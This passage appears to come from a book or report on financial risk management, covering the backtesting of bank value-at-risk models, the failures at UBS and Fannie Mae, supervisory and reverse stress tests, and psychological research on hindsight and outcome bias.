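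*An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017) extended the study past the crisis and found that VaR became too high again, as one would expect if the banks' data still included the crisis after markets had calmed. *Value-at-Risk at Commercial Banks Before, During and After Financial Crisis* (Tran, Gilder and Joseph) used data from seven banks between 2001 and 2014 and also found that banks tended to overstate VaR.

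In their 2014 study, O'Brien and Szerszeń produced better forecasts than the banks' own by applying GARCH, a standard statistical method that gives recent volatility more weight, to each bank's past profits and losses. In the crisis, exceptions to these forecasts did not cluster, and at the two worst banks they were much less frequent. There were still too many exceptions, and the method overreacted to large one-day losses. A bank also could not manage its trading with this simple version alone, because it does not show which positions the risk comes from.

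### Why a clean record meant little

An accurate 99% VaR has less than a 1% chance of producing no exceptions in 500 days. If a bank had none for several years before 2007, that was a sign that its model was wrong, though the bank could easily have taken it as proof of caution. Supervisors had no reason to object, because the error led the bank to hold more capital.

A backtest over calm days shows only how a model performs on calm days. Two models might give the same forecast while volatility is 1%, but only one might adjust when it rises to 3%. Their backtests would be identical until then, so more calm data would not have helped a supervisor choose between them. The supervisor needed to test each model on an earlier period of turmoil. Berkowitz and O'Brien had already published such a test, so this criticism of VaR does not depend on hindsight about 2007.

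The evidence still covers only a few banks, whose names are confidential. All five banks in the later study had records for the whole crisis, so the sample probably leaves out firms that collapsed early in it.

### Twenty-five standard deviations

In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, said the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". He was explaining why one of its hedge funds had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year.

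In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how often large losses would occur if they followed a normal curve. A loss of at least two standard deviations would occur about one trading day in 44, and a loss of at least five about once in 14,000 years. The expected wait for a loss of at least eight would be much longer than the age of the universe, and for 25 it would be about 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years. Dowd and colleagues concluded that Goldman had been either unbelievably unlucky or incompetent.

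They considered the objection that real markets have fat tails, meaning that extreme moves are more common than on a normal curve. They dismissed it in a footnote, arguing that even if the probability were 10¹⁰⁰ times higher, the event would still be practically impossible. But fat tails can raise the probability by much more than that. On a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a fat-tailed curve that statisticians often use, a loss of 25 standard deviations happens about once in 300 years.

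Several such days in a row are still very hard to explain as bad luck. More likely, Goldman's estimate of the standard deviation was out of date. If volatility had risen tenfold, a move of 25 old standard deviations would be only 2.5 new ones, which even a normal curve produces about once in 160 days.

The remark became a popular example of VaR's failure, but it concerned a hedge fund's models, so it is not a backtest of a bank's VaR. It still shows the danger of relying on data from a calm period. The economist John Kay notes that Viniar's successor, Harvey Schwartz, reported a "20-plus standard deviation" event in January 2015, when the Swiss central bank stopped capping the franc's value against the euro. The cap had lasted more than three years. A bank that looked back over those years would have found few large movements, and none caused by the end of the cap.

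### UBS and the bonds with no measured risk

UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, wrote down about $42.8 billion on American mortgage bonds and related securities in 2007 and the first half of 2008. About half of this came from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A bank creates a CDO by bundling many bonds, here mostly backed by mortgages, and dividing the income into slices. If borrowers default, the lowest slices take the losses first. UBS sold some slices but kept the safest, which it called super senior and which had the top credit rating, AAA. By mid-2007 it held about $50 billion of them.

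The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) describes how these holdings escaped notice. UBS's risk staff relied heavily on the AAA rating and treated the positions as "VaR neutral", meaning they added nothing to VaR. The bank's key internal risk reports therefore left them out. Most business lines had no separate limit on how much they could hold, and the rules required very little capital for such highly rated securities.

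A AAA rating did not mean the same thing for a CDO as for a government bond. When house prices fall across a country, many borrowers default together, and the losses can quickly use up the CDO's lower slices. UBS had bought protection on some of its holdings, but part of that protection covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses. Senior managers saw only net figures, which left out any position the bank considered hedged. Some of the other protection came from specialist insurers who had guaranteed many similar bonds, so they were most likely to fail when UBS needed them to pay. One event could therefore disable both the main defence and its backup, as with the basement generators at Fukushima.

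UBS's CDO traders were also convinced that they could find buyers for the $50 billion at short notice. Another department had put spare cash into AAA bonds backed by mortgages, car loans and student loans, expecting to sell them within a month at an acceptable price. The department could not do so, and UBS lost nearly $2 billion on bonds that were meant to be its cash reserve. The bank preferred tradable securities partly because it had lost heavily in the 1990s on Swiss commercial mortgages, which were hard to sell.

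People inside the bank had raised some of these assumptions. Its internal auditors told a risk committee that the protection under a AAA-rated slice could disappear suddenly, and the commission found no evidence that anyone followed this up. The bank had considered harsher settings for its risk models but rejected them as unrealistic. UBS's analysts published pessimistic research on American mortgages, although they did not expect AAA securities to suffer. In May 2007 managers in the bond business were still planning to expand, which would have required much higher VaR limits.

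The commission based its findings partly on UBS's own investigation. According to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*, the bank's general counsel and internal auditors prepared it with help from outside law firms and accountants. The auditors were judging events in which they had a part, since none of their reviews of the investment bank had warned of the danger from subprime mortgages. The commission did its own interviews and confirmed the bank's conclusions. It also wrote that nobody could have foreseen the practical effects of the crisis, which excused its own failure as a supervisor to see the danger. Yet it reported that some competitors had begun to reduce their exposure in the third quarter of 2006.

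### The case for VaR

Defenders of VaR argue that nobody should have expected it to describe a crisis. A 99% VaR marks where the worst 1% of days begin, but doesn't measure how bad those days will be. Managers who understand this can still use it as one of several warning signs. The New York Times' *Risk Mismanagement* (2009) reports that in December 2006 VaR and other indicators at Goldman Sachs suggested that something was slightly wrong, and the bank avoided the mortgage losses that hit its rivals the following summer. Viniar stressed that Goldman also checked its businesses' profits and losses every day, so it is hard to tell how much VaR contributed.

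The argument is less convincing when regulators use VaR to set capital, because banks need capital most in a crisis. Even so, the Basel multiplier allowed for some error. In the earlier example, the bank holds $221 million, just enough to cover the 99% ten-day loss after volatility triples. A bank with positions it could sell within ten days might have survived a badly outdated VaR.

The multiplier could not help with UBS's super senior slices, because their VaR was close to zero and tripling it made little difference. The main problem was that staff had judged the positions nearly riskless before calculating VaR. A faster-adjusting model would not have helped if its data contained no sign of the risk.

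Defenders also point out that many large losses lay outside what VaR covered. This is true of defaults on ordinary loans and of the hedge fund Viniar was talking about, but not of UBS's CDOs, which the bank held in its trading book and was supposed to monitor with VaR and stress tests. UBS later removed American mortgages from its daily VaR. In its report for the first quarter of 2008, quoted in Risk.net's *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue*, it called VaR neither "an adequate measure" of the risks in such illiquid positions nor a suitable tool for controlling them. Removing them was sensible, but it meant that a backtest of the remaining VaR did not cover the positions that had done the most damage.

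### Whether the models made banks sell together

Some economists, including Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin, have argued that VaR can make a crisis worse. Banks usually set a limit on each trading desk's VaR. When volatility rises, so does VaR, and a desk already at its limit has to sell. The sales push prices down and volatility up, which raises VaR at other banks and forces them to sell as well. Each bank is following a sensible rule, but the rule depends on the assumption that somebody else will buy.

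This mechanism requires VaR to rise quickly at many banks at once, and there is little sign of this in the banks' records. Berkowitz and O'Brien found that from 1998 to 2000 the VaRs of different banks moved in opposite directions as often as they moved together, even during the turmoil of 1998. In the crisis that began in 2007, VaRs rose together, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.82. But O'Brien and Szerszeń attribute this to banks adjusting their VaRs slowly, over months, and doubt that such gradual increases could have caused the strong feedback the theory predicts.

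Neither study measured what the banks sold. The claim that VaR limits set off sudden joint selling is therefore weakly supported, but a slow rise in VaR could still have pressured banks to sell over several months. Tobias Adrian and Shin argue from other data that large financial firms' VaR follows market volatility with a delay and makes their borrowing rise and fall with the markets.

There is better evidence that banks used similar assumptions to buy the same assets. The Swiss commission writes that virtually all other firms in the market made the same errors as UBS, and that Merrill Lynch and Citigroup also kept super senior slices on their books. All of them could use a AAA rating to justify holding a large position with little capital. When they needed to sell, the most likely buyers already owned too much of the same assets.

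A more accurate VaR might increase the danger of banks all selling at once. In the autumn of 1998, the GARCH forecasts that Berkowitz and O'Brien calculated rose by 80% to 250% at four of the five banks that had exceptions, while the banks' own VaRs changed by between −20% and +30%. If limits had been based on the GARCH forecasts, a desk already at its limit would have had to cut its risk by 44% to 71%. The banks' slower models understated the danger, but they also gave banks less reason to sell in the same week.

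### Stressed VaR and expected shortfall

In 2009 the Basel Committee added stressed VaR to the capital rules. A bank calculates VaR for its current positions using a year of market movements from a period of severe stress, such as 2007 to 2008, and holds capital against both this and its ordinary VaR. Its capital requirement therefore no longer depends entirely on recent markets, which may have been calm, but the stressed figure is a good guide only if the next crisis resembles the chosen one, at least in which prices fall and which fall together. Supervisors also began to test banks against scenarios that they had designed themselves.

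The Committee later decided to replace VaR with expected shortfall as the basis for capital. Under the new rules, expected shortfall is the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. Suppose each of two portfolios has 25 bad days in 1,000. The first loses $10 million on each bad day. The second loses $10 million on each of 20 bad days and $200 million on each of the other five. Both have a 99% VaR of $10 million, but their expected shortfalls are $10 million and $48 million.

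If returns follow a normal curve, the change makes almost no difference, because expected shortfall at this level is 2.34 standard deviations and 99% VaR is 2.33. It matters for portfolios with rare, very large losses, which are also the hardest to estimate. A bank with only 250 days of data on the second portfolio has about a 29% chance of seeing none of the $200 million losses. O'Brien and Szerszeń calculated expected shortfall for their banks and found it reasonably close to the average loss on exception days before the crisis but too low during it.

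The new rules address some of the other assumptions more directly. Banks must assume that less liquid positions take longer to sell, and may not use their own models for securitised products such as CDOs. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* still requires backtesting, now for individual trading desks as well as the whole bank. The backtest still counts VaR exceptions, because counting the days when a loss exceeded a threshold is much easier than checking an estimated average of very rare losses.

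### The rules in 2026

The Committee published the first version of these rules, called the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, in 2016, but many large banks still do not have to follow them. In June 2026 the European Commission announced that it would delay them for three years to see what the United States and Britain did (Reuters, *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards*, 2026). The American proposal still had no deadline in May (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026).

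American banks have continued to use VaR to calculate capital requirements, and the old pattern has returned in a milder form. Risk.net's *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes* counts backtesting exceptions at about three dozen banks. From the second quarter of 2020 to the third quarter of 2021, the banks together had at most seven exceptions in any quarter. Markets then became more volatile, and in the second quarter of 2022 fourteen of the banks had a total of 30 exceptions.

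Where the new rules apply, banks can choose between their own models and a standardised formula set by regulators. Bank of Montreal and UBS both chose the formula (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). Risk managers expect the reforms now under discussion to increase banks' use of their own models only slightly (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*).

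A bank cannot lower its capital requirement under the formula by choosing a convenient window, but the formula also relies on assumptions about correlation. In December 2026 European dealers were asking for a new correlation setting that would give them credit for spreading their positions across different kinds of asset (Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*). If regulators choose a setting that is wrong in a crisis, every bank using the formula will have the same error. Regulators will also find the error harder to detect, because the formula does not produce a daily forecast that they can compare with a bank's losses.

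## Stress tests and the search for the scenario that breaks a plan

Supervisors can use a stress test to examine a crisis that is missing from recent market data, which banks cannot do with ordinary value-at-risk. But someone has to choose the scenario, and a bank may pass only because that person chose the wrong one.

### How a supervisor tests a bank

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tested 32 large banks in 2026. In its scenario, unemployment rises by nearly 5.5 percentage points to 10%, house prices fall by about 30%, and commercial property prices fall by 39%, according to regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). The Fed uses these figures to model how much each bank would lose on loans and trading, and how much it would still earn.

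Suppose a bank has $24 billion of capital and $200 billion of assets, after regulators adjust the assets for risk. Its capital ratio is 12%. In the stress test scenario, it loses $12 billion and earns $4 billion, so its capital falls to $16 billion and its ratio to 8%. Since 2020, the Fed has added this four-point drop, plus a year's planned dividends, to a bank's basic capital requirement (Barr 2025, *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*). If the basic requirement is 4.5% and the dividends come to half a point, this bank must hold 9%. If the scenario is too mild, the bank is required to hold too little capital.

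Barr, a Fed governor, was at the US Treasury in 2009 when officials first used such a test to calm a crisis. They tested 19 institutions and told ten to raise a total of $75 billion. Nine of the ten found private investors within six months, and confidence in the banks recovered. The government had promised to supply capital to any bank that could not raise it, and Barr acknowledges that this promise played a big role. The episode is better evidence that a credible test can reassure investors than that the test's scenario was right.

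### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

An earlier American stress test had gone very badly. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages or guarantee them for investors, and in June 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion worth. In 1992 Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to regulate the two companies and told it to use a stress test to set their capital requirements. The test took effect in 2002. That year three prominent economists concluded, in a paper published by Fannie Mae, that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

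Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government took them over as insolvent, and they eventually needed $187.5 billion of public money.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), the Federal Reserve economists Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the part of the test that dealt with 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about 75% of the companies' business, and found that the scenario was too mild. By law, OFHEO had to start from the worst regional losses on record, and it chose loans made in four southern states in 1983 and 1984. It took its house prices from that part of the country too. Prices in the scenario rose by 2% over the first ten quarters and then fell by 11% from their peak, whereas national prices fell by almost 18% after 2006. Borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan,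 so many loans in the scenario got through their riskiest period while prices were still rising.

The model was wrong as well. OFHEO had estimated it from mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. To separate this error from the scenario's, Frame and colleagues ran the model with actual house prices and interest rates. For the end of 2007, it still predicted a two-year default rate of about 0.5%, when the true rate was about 2%. Re-estimating the model every quarter would have roughly halved the errors after 2006. In the data from before 2000, borrowers who had borrowed more than 90% of a home's value were about four times as likely to default as those who had borrowed less than 60%, but by the end of 2008 they were 16 times as likely.

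The researchers then calculated when the test would have required more capital for these mortgages than the legal minimum of 0.45%:

| Model | With OFHEO's house prices | With actual house prices after 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Updated every quarter, with more data on borrowers and local conditions | Near the end of 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

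The dates in the right-hand column depend on hindsight, because nobody in 2006 could have used prices from the following years. Frame and colleagues accept that a crisis worse than the scenario does not by itself show that a test was badly designed, since a test severe enough to prevent every failure might cost more than it was worth. Failing to update the model is harder to excuse. But updating alone would have produced the warning only about nine months earlier, when house prices were already falling and the companies would have struggled to raise money.

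The warning came so late partly because OFHEO tested only the mortgages the companies already had. More than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test in 2005 could not include them. Officials knew that the test left out future loans and kept it that way. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, advised OFHEO not to add them because any guess about them would be speculative. That was true, but leaving them out in effect assumed that they would not matter.

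### Silicon Valley Bank and the direction of interest rates

Silicon Valley Bank took in large deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term government and mortgage bonds. The borrowers were unlikely to default, but bonds with fixed payments lose value when interest rates rise. The percentage loss is roughly the rise in rates multiplied by the bond's duration, the average wait for its payments. A bond with a duration of six years loses about 18% if rates rise by three percentage points.

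Between March 2022 and February 2023 the Fed raised its main interest rate from near zero to above 4.5%. At the end of 2022 Silicon Valley Bank had about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, and about $16 billion of shareholders' capital. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

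In the Fed's main scenario for 2022, short-term rates stayed near zero and long-term rates fell. In February 2023, a month before Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Fed published a new scenario in which short-term rates dropped back to near zero. These choices made sense for a deep recession, the event the Fed had in mind, because central banks usually cut rates in a recession. But falling rates would have raised the value of the bank's bonds.

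The Fed was not due to test Silicon Valley Bank until 2024, so its choice of scenario did not cause it to miss the bank's failure. Congress had relaxed the rules for medium-sized banks in 2018, and the Fed's 2019 rules gave growing banks time to adjust after they passed $100 billion in assets, as Silicon Valley Bank did in 2021. Even if the Fed had tested the bank in 2022 or 2023, it would probably still have missed the risk.

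A scenario with rising rates might not have been enough either, because the capital rules let a bank of this size leave most unrealised losses on its bonds out of its capital, and the Fed's test did not model a run by depositors. The Fed would also have needed to count those losses and estimate when depositors would leave.

The bank's managers had made a similar mistake. The Fed's review of the failure, led by Barr and released in April 2023, found that they had removed hedges against rising rates because they were more concerned about falling ones. When the bank's calculations showed too much interest-rate risk, the managers assumed that depositors would stay longer, which made the figures look better. The Fed also criticised its own supervisors for acting too slowly.

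OFHEO's test was better in one respect, because nobody had to predict whether interest rates would rise or fall. The 1992 law required two scenarios, one in which the ten-year rate could fall by up to half and another in which it could rise by up to three quarters.

### Publishing the Fed's models and scenarios

On 30 September 2026 the Fed's board voted 6–1 to ask for public comment on its scenarios and models every year (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It had published its models for comment in October 2025. According to Bao, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, the final rules closely follow the proposals, and the annual comment on models will cover significant changes to those models. From 2028 the Fed will average each bank's last two stress test results. It expects the reforms to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially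 changing their overall level.

Banks had pressed for this for years. In December 2024 their trade associations sued the Fed, complaining that its opaque models produced volatile and sometimes unjust requirements (Hintze, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argues that public comment will help it correct deficiencies in the models. Her argument is reasonable, since outsiders may notice errors that the Fed's staff have missed, but OFHEO's model was also public and nobody got it updated.

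Barr, who cast the only vote against the proposals, argues in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that banks will prepare for the test instead of for a crisis. Suppose the Fed's model assigns a 5% loss to two kinds of loan, but a bank knows that one would really lose 4% and the other 8%. If the bank moves $10 billion from the safer loans to the riskier ones, which pay more interest, its test result stays the same but its true loss in a crisis rises by $400 million. The Fed could stop banks from rearranging their assets to suit a particular scenario by measuring those assets before it publishes the scenario. Banks could still adapt to the models, which change little from year to year.

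Banks have already done something similar with less information. In the late 2010s some bought short-term protection against a deep recession like the one in the test. It was cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and it reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. Barr notes that the protection would have been far too expensive to renew once a real recession began. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

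Barr also expects banks to object only to assumptions that raise their capital requirements, so their comments would gradually make the test easier. If all banks rely on the Fed's models, they may neglect their own and crowd into the assets the test penalizes least, just as many banks crowded into AAA-rated mortgage securities before 2008.

He cites Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as a precedent. OFHEO had to give enough detail for anyone to run its test, so it published every equation, and changing one was cumbersome. But Frame and colleagues also blame the companies' political power and OFHEO's dependence on Congress for its yearly budget, so the case does not isolate the effect of disclosure. They say disclosure would have allowed the companies to take risks the model missed, but they do not show that the companies did so.

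The reforms have already delayed updates to banks' capital requirements. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) kept the existing stress-test requirements until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on its models. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, called this the stagnation he had predicted. In June the banks' total capital fell by less in the test than in any year since the 2020 reform, according to Campbell (2026), in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*. A single year's results cannot show whether the banks had become safer or the test easier. Barr had warned that the 2026 scenario was relatively mild. He had also calculated that changes to three groups of models would have added about $115 billion to projected capital in earlier tests, though the Fed expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of this.

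Barr would rather separate the test from capital requirements, so that the Fed could run several scenarios and change them freely. Banks would have less reason to prepare for the test, but a bad result would also have less immediate effect on them.

### Starting from the failure

In a reverse stress test, planners start from a given failure and look for scenarios that would produce it. The council with the flood wall would ask what could put half a metre of water in its streets. A rising river is one answer, but someone might well also think of rain trapped behind the wall.

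In December 2009 the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, published rules requiring banks, insurers and some other firms to identify the scenarios most likely to make their business unviable. The rules took effect a year later. They counted a firm as unviable before it became insolvent, at the point when customers, lenders or trading partners would no longer deal with it. This was sensible, because a bank can meet its capital requirements until the day its depositors leave, as Silicon Valley Bank did.

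The Basel Committee had recommended reverse stress tests earlier in 2009. European banking supervisors included them in guidelines in 2010, and American regulators did so in 2012, in guidance for banks with more than $10 billion in assets. Silicon Valley Bank was large enough for the American guidance to apply, so recommending a reverse stress test does not guarantee that a bank will do it well or act on the results.

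### Finding the most likely way to fail

A bank could lose a given amount in countless ways. One method of choosing among them is to look for the most likely, and in a simple case an exact formula gives it.

Write the shocks as a list x, and suppose the bank's loss is w′x, where w lists the loss from one unit of each shock. Suppose also that the shocks follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a covariance matrix S, a table showing how much each shock varies and how closely the shocks move together. A combination of shocks is then less likely the larger x′S⁻¹x is. The analyst therefore minimises x′S⁻¹x among all the combinations that cause a loss of L. The solution is a multiple of Sw, and choosing the multiple that gives a loss of exactly L leads to:

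x = L × Sw ÷ (w′Sw)

Let the first shock be a fall in house prices and the second a rise in unemployment, both measured in standard deviations. The bank loses $2 billion for each unit of the first and $1 billion for each unit of the second, so w = (2, 1). Each shock has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.5. Then:

- Sw = (2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5, 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) = (2.5, 2)
- w′Sw = 2 × 2.5 + 1 × 2 = 7

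For a loss of $7 billion, x = 7 × (2.5, 2) ÷ 7 = (2.5, 2). The most likely way to lose that much is for house prices to fall by 2.5 standard deviations while unemployment rises by 2. A fall in house prices of 3.5 standard deviations with no change in unemployment would cost the same, but it is about a hundred times less likely because the two shocks tend to occur together.

The search can find only failures that the loss model can represent. Suppose the bank also owns bonds that lose $3 billion for each unit rise in interest rates, but its model records no loss on them. Interest rates have a variance of 1 and tend to fall in recessions, so their covariance with each of the other shocks is −0.5. The formula gives these answers for a loss of $7 billion:

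| Loss model | Fall in house prices | Rise in unemployment | Change in interest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds ignored, w = (2, 1, 0) | 2.5 | 2 | −1.5 |
| Bonds included, w = (2, 1, 3) | 1 | 0.5 | +1.5 |

If the model ignores the bonds, the search leads to a deep recession with falling rates, much like the Fed's scenarios before Silicon Valley Bank failed. The bank would lose only $2.5 billion in that recession, because its bonds would gain $4.5 billion. If the model includes the bonds, the most likely route to a $7 billion loss is a mild downturn with rising rates. Neither search can find a run by depositors, because none of the three shocks represents one.

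Real losses are seldom proportional to the shocks that cause them, and extreme shocks are more common than a normal distribution implies, so analysts usually have to search by computer for the scenarios that would break a plan. They may find several very different ones that are about equally likely. They should show managers all of these, because a manager who sees only the most likely one will again plan for a single scenario.

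### The ECB's exercise in 2026

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. On 31 July 2026, it published the results of a reverse stress test of 110 of them (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) explains that each bank had to find geopolitical events that would reduce its main capital ratio by at least three percentage points, for example from 16% to 13%. About a fifth of the banks chose a larger reduction.

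The banks designed their own scenarios and used their own models. They could assume that central banks would change interest rates, but not that governments would approve new support. The ECB asked for the scenario most relevant to each bank, even if it was not the most likely one.

The banks proposed varied scenarios, including wars, sanctions, energy shortages and cyberattacks. About a quarter mentioned a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. This variety is an advantage over an ordinary test, in which one poor choice by the supervisor affects every bank. But the conflicts they named most often, such as the war in Ukraine and the trade dispute between China and the United States, were already in the news. The exercise was probably better at showing how a known danger could hurt a bank than at finding new ones.

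Some banks needed enormous shocks to reach the target. If a bank's model shows its capital ratio falling by 0.2 points for each 1% fall in GDP, GDP has to fall by 15% before the bank loses three points. According to the ECB, the bank may take few risks, or its model may not respond enough to worsening conditions. The size of the shock does not show which is true, so supervisors have to examine the model. In some banks' simulations, loan losses even fell as conditions worsened.

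Some banks were too optimistic about their balance sheets, expecting their lending to grow during the crisis and bring in income to offset their losses. Several also expected little trouble paying depositors and lenders, despite losing so much capital. The median bank's liquidity coverage ratio, which compares its liquid assets with the cash it would need over 30 days of stress, fell only from 186% to 163%, far above the minimum of 100%. Many banks still model losses of capital and withdrawals of cash almost separately, which is worrying after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank.

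The most useful finding concerns what the banks planned to do in response. These were some of their plans:

| Action | Share of banks |
|---|---|
| Suspend dividends or cut other payments to investors | 59% |
| Reduce or stop new business | 50% |
| Sell loans or other assets | 40% |
| Raise new capital | 22% |

Each action looks reasonable for one bank. But 40% of 110 banks is 44, and if they all try to sell loans in the same crisis, they will all need buyers at once. If half the banks cut new business, companies will find it harder to borrow, which could deepen the recession. No bank could find this problem in its own test, because it depends on what the other banks do. The ECB could see it because it had all 110 plans.

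The ECB's exercise looked for what would make a bank lose 300 basis points of capital, not what would destroy it. The ECB chose that target, which it calls "not excessively severe", because European banking systems that lost capital in past crises typically lost 225 to 250 basis points in a year. The British rules of 2009 set a harder test. The results of the ECB's exercise will not change its guidance on how much extra capital banks should hold, although serious weaknesses could affect a bank's requirements through the ECB's assessment of its management.

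### Searching for weak points outside finance

Planners outside finance also work backwards from failure, often without estimating probabilities. In RAND's assumption-based planning, they look for events that could make a plan's important assumptions false. Besides using signposts and hedging actions, planners take shaping actions to keep an assumption true. For example, a bank that depends on a few large depositors could offer them longer contracts. Because the method needs no computer model, planners can consider things that are hard to quantify, such as whether an ally will keep a promise, but their findings depend on who takes part.

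Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND described a more mathematical method, robust decision making, in 2003. Analysts use a computer model to test a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They pick out the futures in which it does badly and use statistical methods to find what those futures have in common. They then change the plan and test it again, looking for a version that does acceptably well in most futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

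Lempert and his colleague David Groves reported in 2010 using this method with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water east of Los Angeles. They found that its existing plan could become very expensive if rainfall fell sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the groundwater. In the model, the plan did better if the agency monitored conditions and adjusted it over time, and better still if the agency also expanded groundwater storage and water recycling sooner. Nobody had to agree on how likely a drier climate was, which helped because neither the agency's managers nor the experts had a reliable figure.

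These findings come from simulated futures, so they do not cover anything the model leaves out. An earthquake that cut the aqueducts would not appear among the expensive outcomes unless an analyst had included it. Planners could reduce this problem by first using assumption-based planning to decide what the model should contain.

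## Experiments on hindsight, and the problem of studying only failures

Planners run exercises and stress tests before the event, but most of what is known about failed preparations comes from investigators working afterwards. They know how things ended and chose the case because it ended badly. Knowing the ending distorts their judgment of what people could have foreseen, and psychologists have measured how much. Studying only failures is a separate problem that would remain even if every investigator were perfectly fair.

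### Judging a war after learning who won

Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), gave students in Israel a 150-word account of the war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which began in 1814. The account did not say how the war ended. One group estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same account with an added sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the real one, a different one for each group, so three of these groups were told something false.

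Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory over the Gurkhas a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory was 21% among students who did not know the outcome and 38% among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff ran the test six times with four different events. In all 24 comparisons, people who were told an outcome rated it more likely than those who were not, by an average of 11 percentage points.

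Asking people to ignore the ending hardly helped. When Fischhoff told new students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending, the gap was still 9 points. It was also about 9 points when students had to guess the answers of others who had not known it. Members of an inquiry face a similar task, since they have to work out what officials could have seen at the time.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who read that the British won rated the relevance of this detail at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who read that the Gurkhas won rated it at 4.1. An investigator choosing twenty documents from a file of thousands makes the same kind of judgment about relevance.

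### A flood, before and after

Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) tested how 76 Stanford students judged a precaution. In the story, the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge and must decide whether to pay an operator through the winter, when no ships pass. Ice or debris could jam under the bridge and cause a flood. The operator costs $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so the operator is worth paying only if the yearly chance of a flood is above 10%.

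Some students heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before any flood. The rest heard nearly the same evidence at a trial, after a flood had damaged a bakery, and were told to judge the city by what it knew when it decided. Only 24% of the students at the hearing would have hired the operator, but 57% of those at the trial thought the city should have.

Part of the gap may come from the setting, because a trial encourages people to blame somebody. The 10% threshold probably matters too, since many of the students' estimates were on either side of it, at 5% or 15%. If someone would have said 8% before the flood and says 12% afterwards, a shift of only four points reverses the verdict. Inquiries often have to decide whether a danger was likely enough to act on, so a small bias can have a large effect on their conclusions too.

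### Good decisions with bad results

People also judge a decision by its result even when they already know the odds, which is called outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3, for incorrect and inexcusable, to 3, for clearly correct. In one case, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The average rating was 0.85 if the operation succeeded and −0.05 if the man died. The students already knew the death rate, so they learned nothing new about the risk from his death.

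*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated this case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Ratings of the decision differed between success and failure by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a larger gap than in the original. The gap was still 0.64 among people who said outcomes should not count.

Outcomes can still be fair evidence, though. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that courts have no consistent way of deciding when an outcome bears on the quality of a decision. Suppose nine power plants in ten are well built, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, and the tenth is badly built, with a chance of 1 in 500. Someone who knows only that a plant has had an accident should raise the probability that it was badly built from 10% to 69%. An investigator who has already seen from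 the drawings that all the generators are in the basement learns much less from the accident. Baron and Hershey likewise consider outcomes useful when we don't know what the decision-maker knew.

### How large the effect is

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, a random person who knows the outcome will give it a higher probability than a random person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. In *The hindsight bias*, an earlier meta-analysis of 122 studies, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) found an effect of about the same size and called it small. They estimated that the bias would change the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people, depending on the task, and in some tasks of nobody.

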